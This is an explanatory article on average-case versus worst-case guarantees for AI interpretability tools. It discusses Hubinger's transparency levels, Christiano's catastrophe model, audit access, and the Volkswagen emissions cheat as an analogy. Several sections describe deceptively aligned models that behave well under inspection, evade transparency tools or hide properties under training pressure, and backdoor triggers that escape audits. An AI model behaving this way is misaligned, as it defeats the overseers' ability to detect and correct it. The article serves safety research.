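# Average-case and worst-case transparency guarantees for AI systems

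## What a transparency tool claims, on average and in the worst case

Transparency research, more often called interpretability, studies what an AI model computes and why. It produces explanations, such as a diagram of the steps behind an answer, a list of the concepts active at some moment, or a reading of whether the model treats a statement as true. Anyone who relies on such an explanation assumes that it fits the model, and this assumption can be weak or strong. An *average-case claim* is a statement that the explanation is right on most inputs, or on average, over a stated distribution of inputs. A *worst-case guarantee* is a statement that it is right for every case in a stated set, including the rarest cases and those an adversary picks. The difference matters little to an engineer debugging a translation system, but it matters a great deal where a single failure could do irreversible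 harm, which is the situation much AI safety writing is concerned with.

### Weights, activations and the tools that read them

A modern AI model is a neural network, in effect a very long series of arithmetic operations. Its *weights* are numbers that are set during training and then stay the same for every input. A large model has billions of them. The network turns an input, such as a sentence, into lists of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, applies a few simple operations, and passes the result to the next layer. These intermediate results, which change with the input, are called *activations*.

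Training sets a model's weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average error on a large set of examples. No programmer writes the steps the trained model follows. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which builds such models, compares the process to growing a plant because people set the conditions, but the structure that emerges is hard to predict or explain.

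*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that researchers can read every weight, repeat every experiment perfectly and alter any activation at will, but still do not understand how the model does what it does. This is *white-box* access; a tester with *black-box* access sees only inputs and outputs. White-box access is especially relevant to the worst case because the weights determine what the model would do on every possible input, including those nobody will ever try, whereas activations record only what it did on the inputs somebody ran.

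Four kinds of tool come up often. A *probe* is a simple classifier applied to a model's activations. For example, a researcher might collect the activations for a thousand true and a thousand false sentences, fit a boundary between the two groups, and use it to sort new sentences.

Single neurons seldom stand for single concepts, because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that addresses this by rewriting the model's activations as a sum of a few *features* from a long list, many of which people can name. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more. On those figures, the list covers at most about 3 per cent of the model's concepts.

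A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components said to carry out one task. In Amodei's example, someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin".

The last tool is the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer, which can be read without access to the model's internals. A reader can take this text as an explanation of the answer, but whether it should count as one is an open question, since the text is also model output.

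All four can produce explanations that are convincing but wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) uses Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between *plausibility*, how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness*, how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. It also cites a test in which the model's weights are scrambled at random. If the method still gives the same explanation, that explanation contains no information about the model. Faithfulness comes in degrees, so anyone who calls an explanation faithful has to specify how faithful it is and on which inputs.

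### Three strengths of claim

Let M(x) be the model's output on an input x, and E(x) the output that an explanation E predicts. Let d measure the gap between them on a scale from 0 to 1, and let ε be the largest gap that the user is willing to tolerate. The explanation agrees with the model on x when

d(E(x), M(x)) ≤ ε

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call agreement between outputs behavioural faithfulness. Their stricter notion, explanatory faithfulness, requires the intermediate steps of the explanation to match the model's activations layer by layer, so d must compare activations instead of outputs. This rules out an explanation that reaches the right answer through the wrong intermediate steps. But their definition still applies only "over some data distribution D", which leaves open whether the explanation matches the model's mechanism elsewhere.

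The formula concerns a single input. A claim about the tool has to cover many, and it can do so in three ways:

1. On average: the mean of d(E(x), M(x)), for x drawn from a distribution D, is at most δ.
2. On all but a fraction p: when x comes from D, the probability that d(E(x), M(x)) exceeds ε is at most p.
3. For every input in a set S: d(E(x), M(x)) ≤ ε for all x in S.

A small average gap can hide large gaps on a few inputs. A mean gap of 0.001 could mean a gap of 0.001 on every input, or perfect agreement on 999 inputs in a thousand and total disagreement on the last. If the mean gap is δ, Markov's inequality implies that the gap exceeds a tolerance ε on at most a fraction δ/ε of inputs, and the mean alone supports no stronger bound. With δ at 0.001 and ε at 0.1, up to one input in a hundred may exceed the tolerance.

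The fractional claim gives the rate of exceptions but doesn't identify them. It becomes a universal claim only when p is too small to allow a single exception, as when every member of S has a probability of at least q under D and p is below q. This doesn't help in practice with language models, because a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of a hundred pieces, and almost all of them have a probability too small for any test to resolve.

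Both of the weaker claims also depend on D, so they may no longer hold when the inputs in use differ from those in testing (*distribution shift*). In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Evan Hubinger makes this point about training, where a developer who builds acceptable behaviour into the training objective gets an average-case guarantee that holds only if there is no shift. Hubinger later ranked kinds of transparency partly by whether they hold in the worst case. A universal claim doesn't depend on how often each input occurs, but it can be weak if S is narrow. For example, a guarantee that covers every tiny variation on one sentence is a worst-case guarantee, but it may be less useful to a safety team than a good average over a month of real traffic.

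Amodei's essay contains both kinds of claim. Anthropic's stated goal for 2027 is that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems", which allows for exceptions and covers problems rather than inputs. Elsewhere, Amodei suggests that looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks, the tricks users employ to get a model to ignore its restrictions. A tool could achieve the first goal and still fall far short of the second.

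None of these is a claim that the model is safe. That conclusion also requires that the explanation itself contain nothing dangerous. If E agrees with M on every input in S and predicts no catastrophe there, then M causes none on S either, provided that ε is small enough that a catastrophe would count as disagreement. If E agrees with M on all but a fraction p of inputs, all of M's catastrophes may occur within that fraction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, describes this problem for circuits, where a circuit that explains a model's average behaviour may miss a pathway that becomes active only on adversarial or unusual prompts.

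### Claim and evidence

The word "guarantee" tends to blur the difference between how much a claim covers and how strong the evidence for it is. An average-case claim can be proved. If a toy network's only inputs are the 10,000 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, running them all gives the exact average agreement between the network and an explanation of it. If the two agree on 9,900 pairs, that result is certain, but the claim is still only about an average. Conversely, a team that attacks a model for a month without success has evidence for a universal claim but no proof. A single counterexample would refute the claim, and failed attacks can prove it only if they cover all of S.

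A reply to Daniel Filan's *An analytic perspective on AI alignment* (2020) shows how broadly the word "guarantee" can be used. The respondent was willing to apply it to the claim that a model which does well on held-out examples will also do well on new ones from the same distribution. This is a modest claim, and statisticians can prove that it holds with high probability. The respondent also considered it a guarantee that a model trained against a sufficiently clever adversary is unlikely to fail on anything within the adversary's search space. This claim is much stronger, but it rests on an argument rather than a proof.

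Most published evidence for faithfulness comes from samples. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a test for language models' explanations of their own answers. An observer sees a model's answer, once with the explanation and once without, and predicts what the model will do on a closely related question. A faithful explanation should make the predictions more accurate. This is a sensible measure of what explanations are usually for, and it separates informative explanations from uninformative ones. But it measures average improvement across a batch of related questions, so an explanation could pass while leaving out a condition that none of those questions tested.

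*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) shows that such evidence can easily fail. It studies replacement networks, simplified stand-ins that researchers train at each layer of a model to expose nameable features. Researchers usually check these networks on clean data. Ladner and Althoff instead changed the input in ways that barely affected its meaning. In five families of openly available models, this flipped the dominant features and therefore the interpretation a person would give. They propose a method that computes an upper limit on the gap between stand-in and model under adversarial changes to the input. The limit is *sound*, meaning that the true gap can never exceed it. It is proven to hold for every change it covers, but it may be loose, and a very loose limit would be of little use to an auditor. They believe these are the first formal guarantees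 for this kind of interpretability in large language models. Elsewhere, worst-case guarantees are still a goal, as the title of *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) indicates.

### One failure in a billion

Suppose that a model behaves well on all inputs except one in a billion, where it does something catastrophic. An auditor draws a million inputs at random from the distribution that the model will meet in use. The probability that at least one of them triggers the failure is

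1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.001

or about 0.1 per cent. In 999 audits out of a thousand, then, the auditor sees a million good answers and nothing else.

The model now goes into a service that handles a billion queries a day, where the expected number of failures is one a day. The chance of at least one failure on any particular day is about 63 per cent, and the chance of a week without any is roughly one in a thousand. An attacker who knows the trigger can cause the failure on every attempt. The weights are the same in all three situations, which differ in how many inputs arrive and who picks them.

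Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm a failure does. A service of that size can easily absorb a thousand-dollar refund for each failure, but if a single failure can do irreversible damage, the impressive average is irrelevant.

The same arithmetic applies to explanations. Let E be a circuit that describes the model correctly but omits the pathway behind the failure. E agrees with M on all but one input in a billion, so a researcher who compares the two on a million random inputs will almost certainly find perfect agreement. Examining the model's internals therefore gains nothing by itself if the explanation is checked on the same sort of sample as the behaviour. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains that training typically maximizes average performance and can leave the probability of rare, harmful events uncontrolled, and that existing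 techniques for estimating that probability depend on finding the bad inputs in a space that may be far too large to search. To do better, transparency tools have to extract information from the weights about inputs that nobody has run.

### How the distinction entered alignment research

Paul Christiano, who founded that centre, had worked on the problem for years. His *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once, and gives the example of a self-driving car that speeds up in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. In the formal model, an agent goes through a series of episodes, each producing a transcript of what it observed and did. During training, an *oracle*, such as a human reviewer, can say whether any transcript, real or invented, is catastrophic. Once the agent is in use, there is no time to ask the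 oracle. The agent's score has two parts that do not trade off against each other: the probability of a catastrophe, and the reward it earns if none occurs.

In principle, developers could prevent catastrophic failures by running the agent in every possible environment before each episode, adding any catastrophic transcript to the training data with a penalty, and repeating the process. Christiano notes that this process provably converges if the agent is a competent learner. But the search grows exponentially, so the practical substitute is an adversary, a second system that learns to construct environments in which the agent fails. Developers then have to hope that the agent won't encounter situations in the real world that cause failures the adversary could not find.

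The model also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. A reader objected that this is a strong assumption, because if the environment can do anything computable and the oracle judges only outcomes, some environments produce the catastrophe regardless of what the agent does. Either the environment must be limited, or the oracle must judge the agent's decisions as well as the outcomes. The objection applies to worst-case guarantees in general, since there may be no guarantee that holds if S contains everything.

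By early 2018 Christiano had argued in general terms that good average performance on the training distribution is not enough, because powerful systems that fail may quickly cause irreversible damage. They must never fail too badly, even on new distributions or with small probability. He wanted to eliminate *malign* failures, in which a system keeps acting competently but pursues a goal nobody intended. He thought that *benign* failures, in which a system meets something new and performs poorly, were neither necessary nor possible to eliminate in the worst case.

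Christiano considered transparency as one of three remedies, alongside adversarial training and formal verification, and his argument for it addresses the one-in-a-billion problem. He argued that malign behaviour needs intelligence, and that a model acquires intelligence only in parts that help it perform on the training data. The machinery behind a malign failure should therefore also run on ordinary inputs, where an inspector could find it without ever hitting the trigger. Christiano called the argument extremely subtle, and a critic replied that transparency adds safety without guaranteeing anything, because nobody can be sure that a tool reveals every way of failing in a form that people understand. The critic seems right about guarantees, but inspection could still work much better than sampling.

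*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) adopts Christiano's division of the field into a low-stakes regime, where no single action is catastrophic and the aim is good average performance, and a high-stakes regime, where the aim is to avoid worst-case failures. Daniel Ziegler credits the split to Christiano in an interview on the AXRP podcast, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022). The reasoning behind the split is that developers can correct small errors by retraining as conditions change, but only until the model makes an error that disables the means of correction.

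Meanwhile, Filan had asked for methods that turn a network into something like pseudocode, which developers could read without running the system. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley announced his post in a June 2018 notice, *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning*. In his 2020 post, he explained that developers need such methods because they cannot simulate every situation a system will meet. For example, nobody knew the factors of the very large number RSA-2048 at the time, so no training run in 2020 could have included them. The factorisation may one day appear in the real world, and a model could in theory behave well until it sees it.

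In the discussion that followed, a reader proposed that the mechanistic approach is about understanding a program's internal structure and how it behaves on arbitrary inputs, while interpretability usually means understanding why a system did something on a particular input. Filan agreed. Quicksort, a standard sorting procedure, is transparent in the first sense, while a person who shows their work in an exam is interpretable only in the second.

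Filan and the reader disagreed about which kind matters more. The reader worried most about deception triggered by some unusual input. He thought a tool for particular inputs could catch it when it arose, whereas a full description of the system would be too long and complex to use. Another participant thought that even if Filan's research succeeded completely, a mechanistically understood system might cost a hundred times as much as an opaque one. Filan conceded that success was uncertain, but he wanted the answer before deployment, because by the time a monitor detects the bad input, the system is already acting on it.

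How much of that effort is justified depends on why one expects a bad input to arrive. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* distinguishes several reasons to assume the worst case and notes that people often confuse them. For example, one might expect an attacker, a very large number of queries, or a model that behaves differently under inspection, and each of these puts different inputs into S.

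## Threat models: where the bad case comes from

A guarantee that covers every input in S still concerns only one model. A laboratory that adopts a tool for finding hidden problems will want to use it on next year's models too, and it may worry about a problem inside a model even if nobody can name an input that triggers it. A worst-case guarantee therefore needs to specify which cases it covers. That choice depends on the *threat model*, a statement of who or what could cause the failure, what it controls and what it knows.

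### Inputs, parts and models

A guarantee over inputs requires an explanation to agree with the model M on every x in S. A guarantee over parts doesn't mention inputs at all. Let P be a property that a part of a model may have, such as checking whether the model is under test. A tool that clears M of P is right only if

there is no part n of M for which P(n) is true.

A guarantee over models requires the tool to be right about every model in some class C. C might contain every model that one laboratory trains, or every model that a hostile supplier could deliver.

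A tool can satisfy one of these requirements and fail the others. An engineer might prove that a small network never outputs a certain word, whatever the prompt, but would need a new proof if the weights changed. A probe might detect lies on 99 per cent of inputs in every model of a family, but it still fails on the remaining 1 per cent.

It is also harder to show that a model lacks a component than to show that it has one. An auditor can prove that a model contains a test detector by finding one, but proving that it contains none requires ruling out every place where one could be. The model may also detect tests only through several components acting together. A model with 1,000 components has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations of them, or about 10³⁰¹, which is too many to check one at a time.

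### Hubinger's eight levels

Evan Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) ranks the tasks of transparency research by difficulty. Its worst case mainly concerns parts of the model, and it contrasts worst-case transparency with best-case rather than average-case transparency. Best-case transparency means picking a piece of the model and understanding it. For example, a researcher might study one attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a text. The researcher is free to choose a head that looks easy, and the answer can be correct but give no information about the other heads. Worst-case transparency requires determining whether a given structure exists anywhere in the model.

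An average-case claim falls somewhere between the two. Hubinger describes success at the lowest level as reliably understanding most of a model's main pieces most of the time, which is close to an average-case claim over the model's parts.

The scheme also separates deceptive from non-deceptive models. A model shows *deceptive alignment* when it behaves well in training because it is trying to pass, while holding other aims. A model that can lie to people is deceptive in this sense only if it also acts on some understanding of its own training.

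Transparency tools also differ in how they relate to training. Some inspect a finished model, while others follow the training process and explain why each structure developed. The most demanding kind provides *robust-to-training transparency*, meaning it stays accurate even when developers train the model against its output. In Hubinger's example, a tool reports that a model cares about gold coins, and the developers add a penalty for that reading to the training objective. If the tool is robust to training and stops reporting that the model cares about gold coins, the model really has stopped caring about them.

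These distinctions yield eight levels, each of which corresponds to a question:

| | Inspecting the model | Following its training | Training against the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best case** | 1. What does this component do? | 2. Why did this component develop? | 3. If training makes a component look right to the tool, is it right? |
| **Worst case, non-deceptive models** | 4. Does X exist anywhere in the model? | 5. What in training led to X, wherever it is? | 6. Can training reliably keep X out of the whole model? |
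| **Worst case, deceptive models** | Part of level 7 | 7. Can the tool find X, and trace its origin, in a model that tries to evade it? | 8. Can training remove the deception itself? |

Progress by 2022 was mostly at the lowest levels. Researchers had worked out individual circuits, and for level 2 Hubinger cited the discovery that "induction heads", which continue a repeated pattern, form suddenly during training in nearly all language models of the usual design. He saw essentially no progress on level 3 and little on level 4. He thought reaching level 6 would put solving alignment within reach.

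He doesn't give inspection of a finished deceptive model its own level because he suspects that it is only feasible for someone who has watched the model form and could see it planning to evade the tool. This is the weakest step in the scheme. Watching all of training might well be sufficient, but that doesn't show that it is necessary.

The ordering also rests on a judgement about which adversary is harder for the tool to withstand, gradient descent at level 6 or the model itself at level 7. Hubinger expects gradient descent to be easier to withstand because it is a simple process that moves in small local steps, which researchers could learn to follow, while a deceptive model may reason as well as a person or better. He acknowledges, however, that gradient descent acts directly on the weights, which the model cannot do, and that training uses far more computation than running the model.

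His strongest point concerns tools that work only on non-deceptive models. Nobody can rely on such a tool without knowing whether the model is deceptive, which the tool cannot detect. Suppose one model in ten is deceptive, a fifth of the others have some ordinary flaw, and a tool finds every ordinary flaw but clears every deceptive model. Out of 100 models, it clears 82, of which 10 are deceptive. A clean result therefore raises the probability of deception from 10 to about 12 per cent. The tool is still useful, since a clean result lowers the chance of a problem of either kind from 28 to about 12 per cent, but all of the remaining risk comes from deceptive models.

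### Checking for precursors

To get around this, Hubinger proposes *precursor checking*, which means looking for something a model needs before it can become deceptive. For example, a model that behaves well now in order to pursue other aims later has to plan some way ahead. If developers could keep a model's planning horizon short throughout training, they might rule out deception without having to recognise it. The tool would only have to work on models that are not yet deceptive, which is why he thinks level 6 might be enough, even though the tools at that level fail on deceptive models.

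Checking for a precursor works only if the precursor is necessary for deception. A model that can become deceptive by another route will pass the check. Hubinger notes that even a short planning horizon may not rule out deception, since a model that has one might cooperate with future versions of itself and so behave like a model that plans far ahead.

Precursor checking works best when useful models can do without the precursor, and it isn't clear that deception has a precursor of this kind. A developer who wants an agent to run a project for several weeks, for example, cannot forbid it to plan ahead.

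### Six sources of bad cases

Failures can also come from sources other than Hubinger's two adversaries, gradient descent and the model. The appropriate guarantee and the access an auditor needs both depend on which source the auditor has in mind. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) adds *outside-the-box* access to black-box and white-box access. It covers information about how developers built and deployed a system, such as code, documentation, training data and internal test results.

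| Source of the bad case | What it controls | What it knows | Access the auditor needs | Guarantee that would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance and distribution shift | Nothing | Nothing | Black-box, plus records of real use | An average-case claim, or a low enough failure rate, over the inputs met in use |
| A user who searches for bad inputs | The input, over many attempts | Earlier outputs, and the weights if they are public | White-box, so that the auditor can attack at least as well as the user | A worst-case guarantee over every input the user can send |
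| A supplier who tampers with weights | The weights or the training data | The trigger, and perhaps the auditor's tools | White-box, plus training data and code | A worst-case guarantee over inputs, from a tool that works on any model the supplier could deliver |
| Training pressure against the tool | Every weight | Nothing beyond the tool's score | White-box, throughout training | Robust-to-training transparency |
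| The model itself | Its outputs and, in part, its own reasoning | Whatever it has learned about tests and tools | White-box, throughout training | A worst-case guarantee over parts that also holds for models that try to evade the tool |
| A developer who games the audit | The system, its documents and sometimes the choice of tests | The test procedure | White-box and outside-the-box, or tests that the developer cannot predict | A claim about the system in real use, from evidence the developer cannot stage |

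When bad cases arise by chance, an average-case claim is often enough. Distribution shift weakens the claim, sometimes by an amount that can be calculated. If the failure rate in testing is p, and no input is more than k times as common in use as it was in testing, then the failure rate in use is at most k × p. For example, if p is one in a million and k is 100, the failure rate in use is at most one in 10,000. But this bound does not cover inputs that could not have occurred in testing, such as the factors of RSA-2048 in Filan's example, because no finite k exists for them.

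When a user searches for bad inputs, it doesn't matter how rare they are. Keeping a model's weights secret denies users white-box access to that model, but it protects the model only partly. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as white-box attacks on an openly available model, which the attackers then tried on the closed ones. White-box methods can also produce prompts that look like gibberish and that a human tester would be very unlikely to think of. If the weights are public, users can change them too. A little further training on harmful examples can undo most of a language model's safety measures, so the set S must then cover altered versions of the model as well as inputs.

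One response is to attack the model's activations directly instead of searching for an input that produces them. This makes the search easier, and Casper and colleagues argue that if a model withstands such attacks, we can be more confident in its worst-case behavior. In principle, if a model behaved acceptably under every change to its activations that an input could cause, no input could make it fail. But these attacks may also find changes that no real input can cause, so a model may fail the test without being dangerous in practice.

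A supplier can plant a *backdoor*, behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. If the trigger is a string of ten word-pieces from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷ candidates, and the auditor is unlikely to find the right one by querying the model. Training data may contain traces of the tampering, but a hostile supplier can hand over a cleaned copy. The auditor can still inspect the weights, but theorems show that some backdoors escape every efficient inspection of them.

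Training pressure needs no hostile party. Suppose developers train a model to minimise

task error + λ × alarm score

where the alarm score comes from a transparency tool and λ sets how much it counts. Gradient descent makes whatever small changes to the weights lower this total. It may remove the property that raised the alarm, or it may leave the property in place in a form that the tool cannot read. Nothing in the formula favours removal.

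A milder version of the pressure arises even if the score is not part of the formula. Suppose a training method always produces bad models, and a tool misses 5 per cent of them, independently each time. A developer who retrains until the tool flags nothing has a better than even chance of getting a bad model past it within 14 runs.

With deceptive alignment, the model itself is the source of the bad case. Hubinger suggests that it could cause the bad case without knowing how its thoughts are encoded in its activations, by adopting a general policy such as acting well until something very strange happens and then reconsidering. He compares this with people who might learn to fool a lie detector by changing how they think, though he grants that researchers can see far more of a network than of a brain.

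This policy is a problem for Christiano's argument that the machinery behind a malign failure should also run on ordinary inputs. The planning machinery would run on those inputs, but it would be planning ordinary things. An inspector would have to find the stored policy, which might be much smaller than that machinery.

It is unclear how far current models could do anything like this. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable broadly deployed model at its release, is less monitorable than its predecessor. This finding rests largely on adversarial evaluations.

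### Volkswagen's emissions software

Car emissions testing provides a well-documented case, from outside AI, of a developer gaming an audit. Before selling a new car in the United States, a manufacturer has to show the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the car's emissions of nitrogen oxides, a group of pollutants, are within the legal limit. The car is tested on a dynamometer, which holds it still while its wheels turn, and follows a fixed sequence of speeds. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a standard sequence for city driving that lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. The test conditions are public so that an independent party can repeat the test fairly, which means that manufacturers also know them in advance.

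According to the statement of facts Volkswagen accepted in its plea agreement with the US Justice Department, supervisors in engine development realised around 2006 that they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the stricter emissions limits due in 2007 and attract enough American buyers. Engineers working under them designed software that recognised the published driving sequences used in emissions tests. When the software detected a test, it ran the car in a mode that met the standard. Otherwise it used a mode that made the emission controls much less effective, and nitrogen oxides sometimes reached 35 times the permitted level.

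Some engineers objected, and in November 2006 they took the matter to a supervisor. The supervisor decided to go ahead and told those at the meeting, in substance, not to get caught. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the company sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts peak emissions slightly higher, at 40 times the standard, and dates the agency's formal notice to September 2015, about nine years after that meeting.

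Contag and colleagues worked out how the defeat device operated from the firmware in the engine's control unit. They found strong evidence that Bosch, which made the unit, created the device and that Volkswagen then enabled it for its own cars. The code compared the distance the car had covered with the time since the engine started. For each test the engineers wanted to recognise, the firmware stored an upper and a lower curve, and a car that stayed between them was probably on a dynamometer. The violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* lists steering-wheel position and barometric pressure as inputs, along with speed and running time. A few firmware versions from December 2014, when California's regulator was already investigating, added a steering-wheel check to the curves.

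The failure happened in normal driving, and the only unusual condition was the test. An average-case claim over ordinary journeys would have been enough for regulators to catch it, without a worst-case guarantee. But their claim covered a different distribution, the test conditions, which the software could distinguish from normal driving. Road tests can close this gap without access to the code. Contag and colleagues note that European authorities were investigating Fiat Chrysler because its cars had emitted much more on the road than in the official tests.

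The researchers wrote a program, CurveDiff, that searches firmware for this kind of curve matching. It finished analyzing 924 firmware images and found a potential defeat device (the legal term for such software) in 406 of them. A typical image took less than two minutes, so the method was at least a hundred times faster than a dynamometer test. The researchers also didn't have to guess which driving conditions would expose the cheating.

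But CurveDiff looks for a known type of defeat device, so it is not a worst-case tool. The researchers found another type by hand in the Fiat 500X, whose software used a timer, and left automatic detection of that type to future work. If CurveDiff finds nothing, the firmware probably doesn't match driving curves, but the car could still cheat in some other way.

The comparison with AI is closest when a developer knows an auditor's questions and trains the model to answer them well. It is looser for deceptive alignment, because engineers wrote the cars' detector on purpose and the researchers had technical documents that named the variables involved. If a neural network learned to recognise its tests, nobody would have written or labelled the detector, and it might be spread over many components. UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests*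 quotes the conclusion of Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers, that "Dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore", and describes the study as a call for techniques that work when a system may be trying to hide its behaviour. For neural networks, those techniques would have to work without documents that help identify the detector.

### What access an audit needs

Casper and colleagues found that, as far as the public knew in January 2024, external audits of the leading AI systems had relied on black-box access, sometimes with limited documentation. They consider this inadequate, partly because no finite number of queries can support a guarantee about a black-box system without further assumptions. They add that a developer who knows the test cases can change the model's answers to those cases without fixing the underlying flaw, much as Volkswagen did with emissions tests.

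Sycophancy, a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, illustrates what white-box access adds. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model treats liberal and conservative users differently. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for differences. White-box access also lets the auditor train a classifier on the model's activations to predict whether the user is liberal or conservative. If the classifier does no better than chance, that is stronger evidence than the conversations alone that the model won't adjust its answers to the user's politics, since the model does not seem to register those politics.

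However, if one classifier fails to find the information, the model may still hold it in a form that a simple probe cannot read. A deceptive model might do this precisely when it matters. White-box access makes a worst-case argument possible, but the auditor still needs a method that covers everything the model could be doing.

Developers object that wider access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can do most of what they need to without a copy of the weights. Under what they call *de facto* white-box access, auditors run their own analyses on the developer's servers, including gradient-based attacks and further training, but cannot copy the weights. Auditors could also work on the developer's premises, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear facilities. A remote system would still need careful design, because some intermediate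 results might let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum that an informative audit requires. It points out that black-box tests are easy to repeat, work on any kind of model, and carry less risk than stronger access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, since a minimum may be far from enough. The paper also claims, more doubtfully, that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how a system would behave in practice. This is nearly true for the inputs tested. Volkswagen's laboratory results were faithful in the same sense, because the cars really did emit that little under those conditions. The mistake was to extend the results to other conditions.

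Casper and colleagues also conclude that interpreting an audit properly requires knowing what access the auditors had and what methods they used. By September 2026, OpenAI's overview of a major model, Astra, mentioned external testing for jailbreaks but didn't specify what access the testers had. That access affects which threat models the results can address. If the testers could only send prompts, their failure to find a jailbreak is stronger evidence about users who search the same way than about users who can transfer white-box attacks from an open model.

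## What tests on typical inputs show and miss

Most evidence about explanations, like most evidence from black-box audits, comes from samples of ordinary inputs. We can work out fairly precisely how much that evidence shows.

### How researchers score a circuit

The most studied circuit in any language model comes from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. It completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the right answer is "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues attributed this behaviour to a circuit of a few dozen attention heads. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, some suppress that name, and others promote the remaining name.

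To test this account, researchers have to see what the circuit does on its own. They usually use *resample ablation*, because deleting the rest of the network would also destroy things the circuit needs, such as general information about grammar. They first record the model's activations on a second, *corrupted* input, such as a sentence of the same form with three unrelated names. They then run the model on the original sentence, but replace the signal on every connection outside the circuit with the recorded one. Information about John and Mary can then reach the output only through the circuit.

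The output of a language model is a probability for every possible next word. Let M(w) be the probability that the full model gives to word w, and C(w) the probability that the circuit gives it. A common measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(M‖C) = Σ M(w) ln [M(w) / C(w)]

The sum runs over all words, and the result is 0 only when the two distributions are identical. If the full model is certain of one word, the divergence depends only on the probability the circuit gives that word. A divergence of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 61 per cent, and a divergence of 5 to less than 1 per cent. Researchers score the circuit by averaging the divergence over many pairs of original and corrupted inputs.

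Wang's group used a different score, the percentage of the full model's preference for the right name over the wrong one that the circuit recovers, and obtained 87 per cent. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the measurement with other reasonable methods, such as cutting individual connections instead of whole components, or replacing signals with those from a single corrupted input instead of an average over many. Some combinations gave scores above 100 per cent and others below zero. The result even changed when they computed a percentage for each sentence and then averaged, instead of averaging first.

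Scores also varied widely between sentences under a single method. The middle half of the scores could span 50 percentage points, and a few extreme scores reached tens of thousands of per cent. Averaging hides this variation because errors in opposite directions cancel out. For example, a circuit that recovers 150 per cent of the preference on one sentence and 50 per cent on the next averages a perfect 100 per cent, despite being wrong on both. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual sentences, and encouraged researchers to report the worst case as well.

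They also found that the correct circuit can depend on the test. They studied tiny networks compiled from known programs, so they already knew how the networks worked. In one of them, a connection carries nothing useful except the position of each word, which is the same for every input. Setting that signal to zero makes the network fail, which suggests that the connection belongs to the circuit, but replacing it with the signal from another input changes nothing, which suggests that it doesn't. A claim that a circuit is faithful is therefore incomplete unless it specifies both the inputs and what replaced the rest of the network. For a worst-case guarantee, the set S would have to contain pairs of inputs rather than single ones.

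### The worst of a million pairs

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked at the input pairs on which a circuit does worst. They tested the indirect-object circuit and two others. The *greater-than* circuit, also in GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. The *docstring* circuit, in a four-layer model, predicts which parameter of a Python function the documentation will describe next. For each circuit, they paired each of 1,000 original inputs with each of 1,000 corrupted inputs, giving a million pairs.

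In the main experiment, any original input could be paired with any corrupted one. A repeat of the experiment used the stricter pairing from earlier work, where the two inputs differ only in the details that matter for the task. For the indirect-object circuit, the names change while the place and the object stay the same.

| Circuit | Pairing | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
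| Indirect object | Free | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Indirect object | Strict | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | Free | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | Strict | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | Free | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | Strict | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The inputs that produce the largest divergences look ordinary. In the worst case, Tiffany and Sean go to the house, and the model must predict who Sean gives a basketball to. The full model strongly predicts "Tiffany", but the circuit's top prediction is "them", and "Tiffany" is not among its top three.

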